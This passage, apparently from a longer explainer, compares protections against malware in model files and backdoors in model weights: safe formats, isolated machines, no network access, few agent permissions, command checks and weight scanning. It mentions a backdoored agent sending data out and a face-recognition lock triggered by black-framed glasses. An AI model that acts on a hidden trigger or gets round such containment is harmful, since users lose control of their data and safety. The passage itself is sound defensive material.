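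Blocking the network after the download prevents malware from sending out stolen files or giving an attacker remote control. It would also have stopped the SilentCall upload, even if nobody had noticed the command. An agent that needs the internet can have a short list of permitted addresses, but this is weaker protection. The JavaScript package described earlier sent stolen files to Hugging Face, which many developers would have put on the list.

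Restricted permissions matter most for agents. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need to run commands or read saved passwords, and without permission to do either, a backdoor can't make it do so. The user can also approve each command. This costs no money, but Pallakonda and colleagues expect people to switch to automatic approval after the agent has produced enough good results.

| Measure | Against malware in the files | Against a backdoor in the weights | Can a small user afford it? |
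|---|---|---|---|
| Safe format or restricted loader | Prevents the pickle attack | No help | Yes, it is free |
| Virtual machine or spare computer | Keeps malware away from other files and keys | Limits the damage an agent can do, but does not correct wrong answers | Yes, with some setting up |
| No network access | Stops remote control and theft over the internet | Stops an agent from sending data out | Yes, unless the model needs the internet |
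| Few permissions | Limits what malware can read or change | Limits what an agent can do | Yes |
| Checking an agent's commands | Little help, because malware can bypass the check | Helps if the command looks dangerous | Yes by hand, and automatic checks need only small models |
| Searching the weights | No help | Finds some backdoors | Sometimes, if the user can run the model and a scanner |
| Training a clean model for comparison | No help | Finds some backdoors | Rarely |

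A hobbyist trying a new chatbot can get most of the available protection by using a model stored in a safe file format and running it without network access on a machine that holds nothing valuable. The main remaining danger is that the hobbyist believes a wrong or harmful answer. Containment also doesn't prevent harm when a developer copies insecure code from the model's output into a real product.

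The door camera company has the same difficulty. Even if it ran the model on a computer with no internet connection, the lock would still open for a stranger in black-framed glasses, because the model has to be able to open the lock. The company would do better to require a badge as well as a recognised face, so that an attacker who knew about the glasses would also have to steal a badge.
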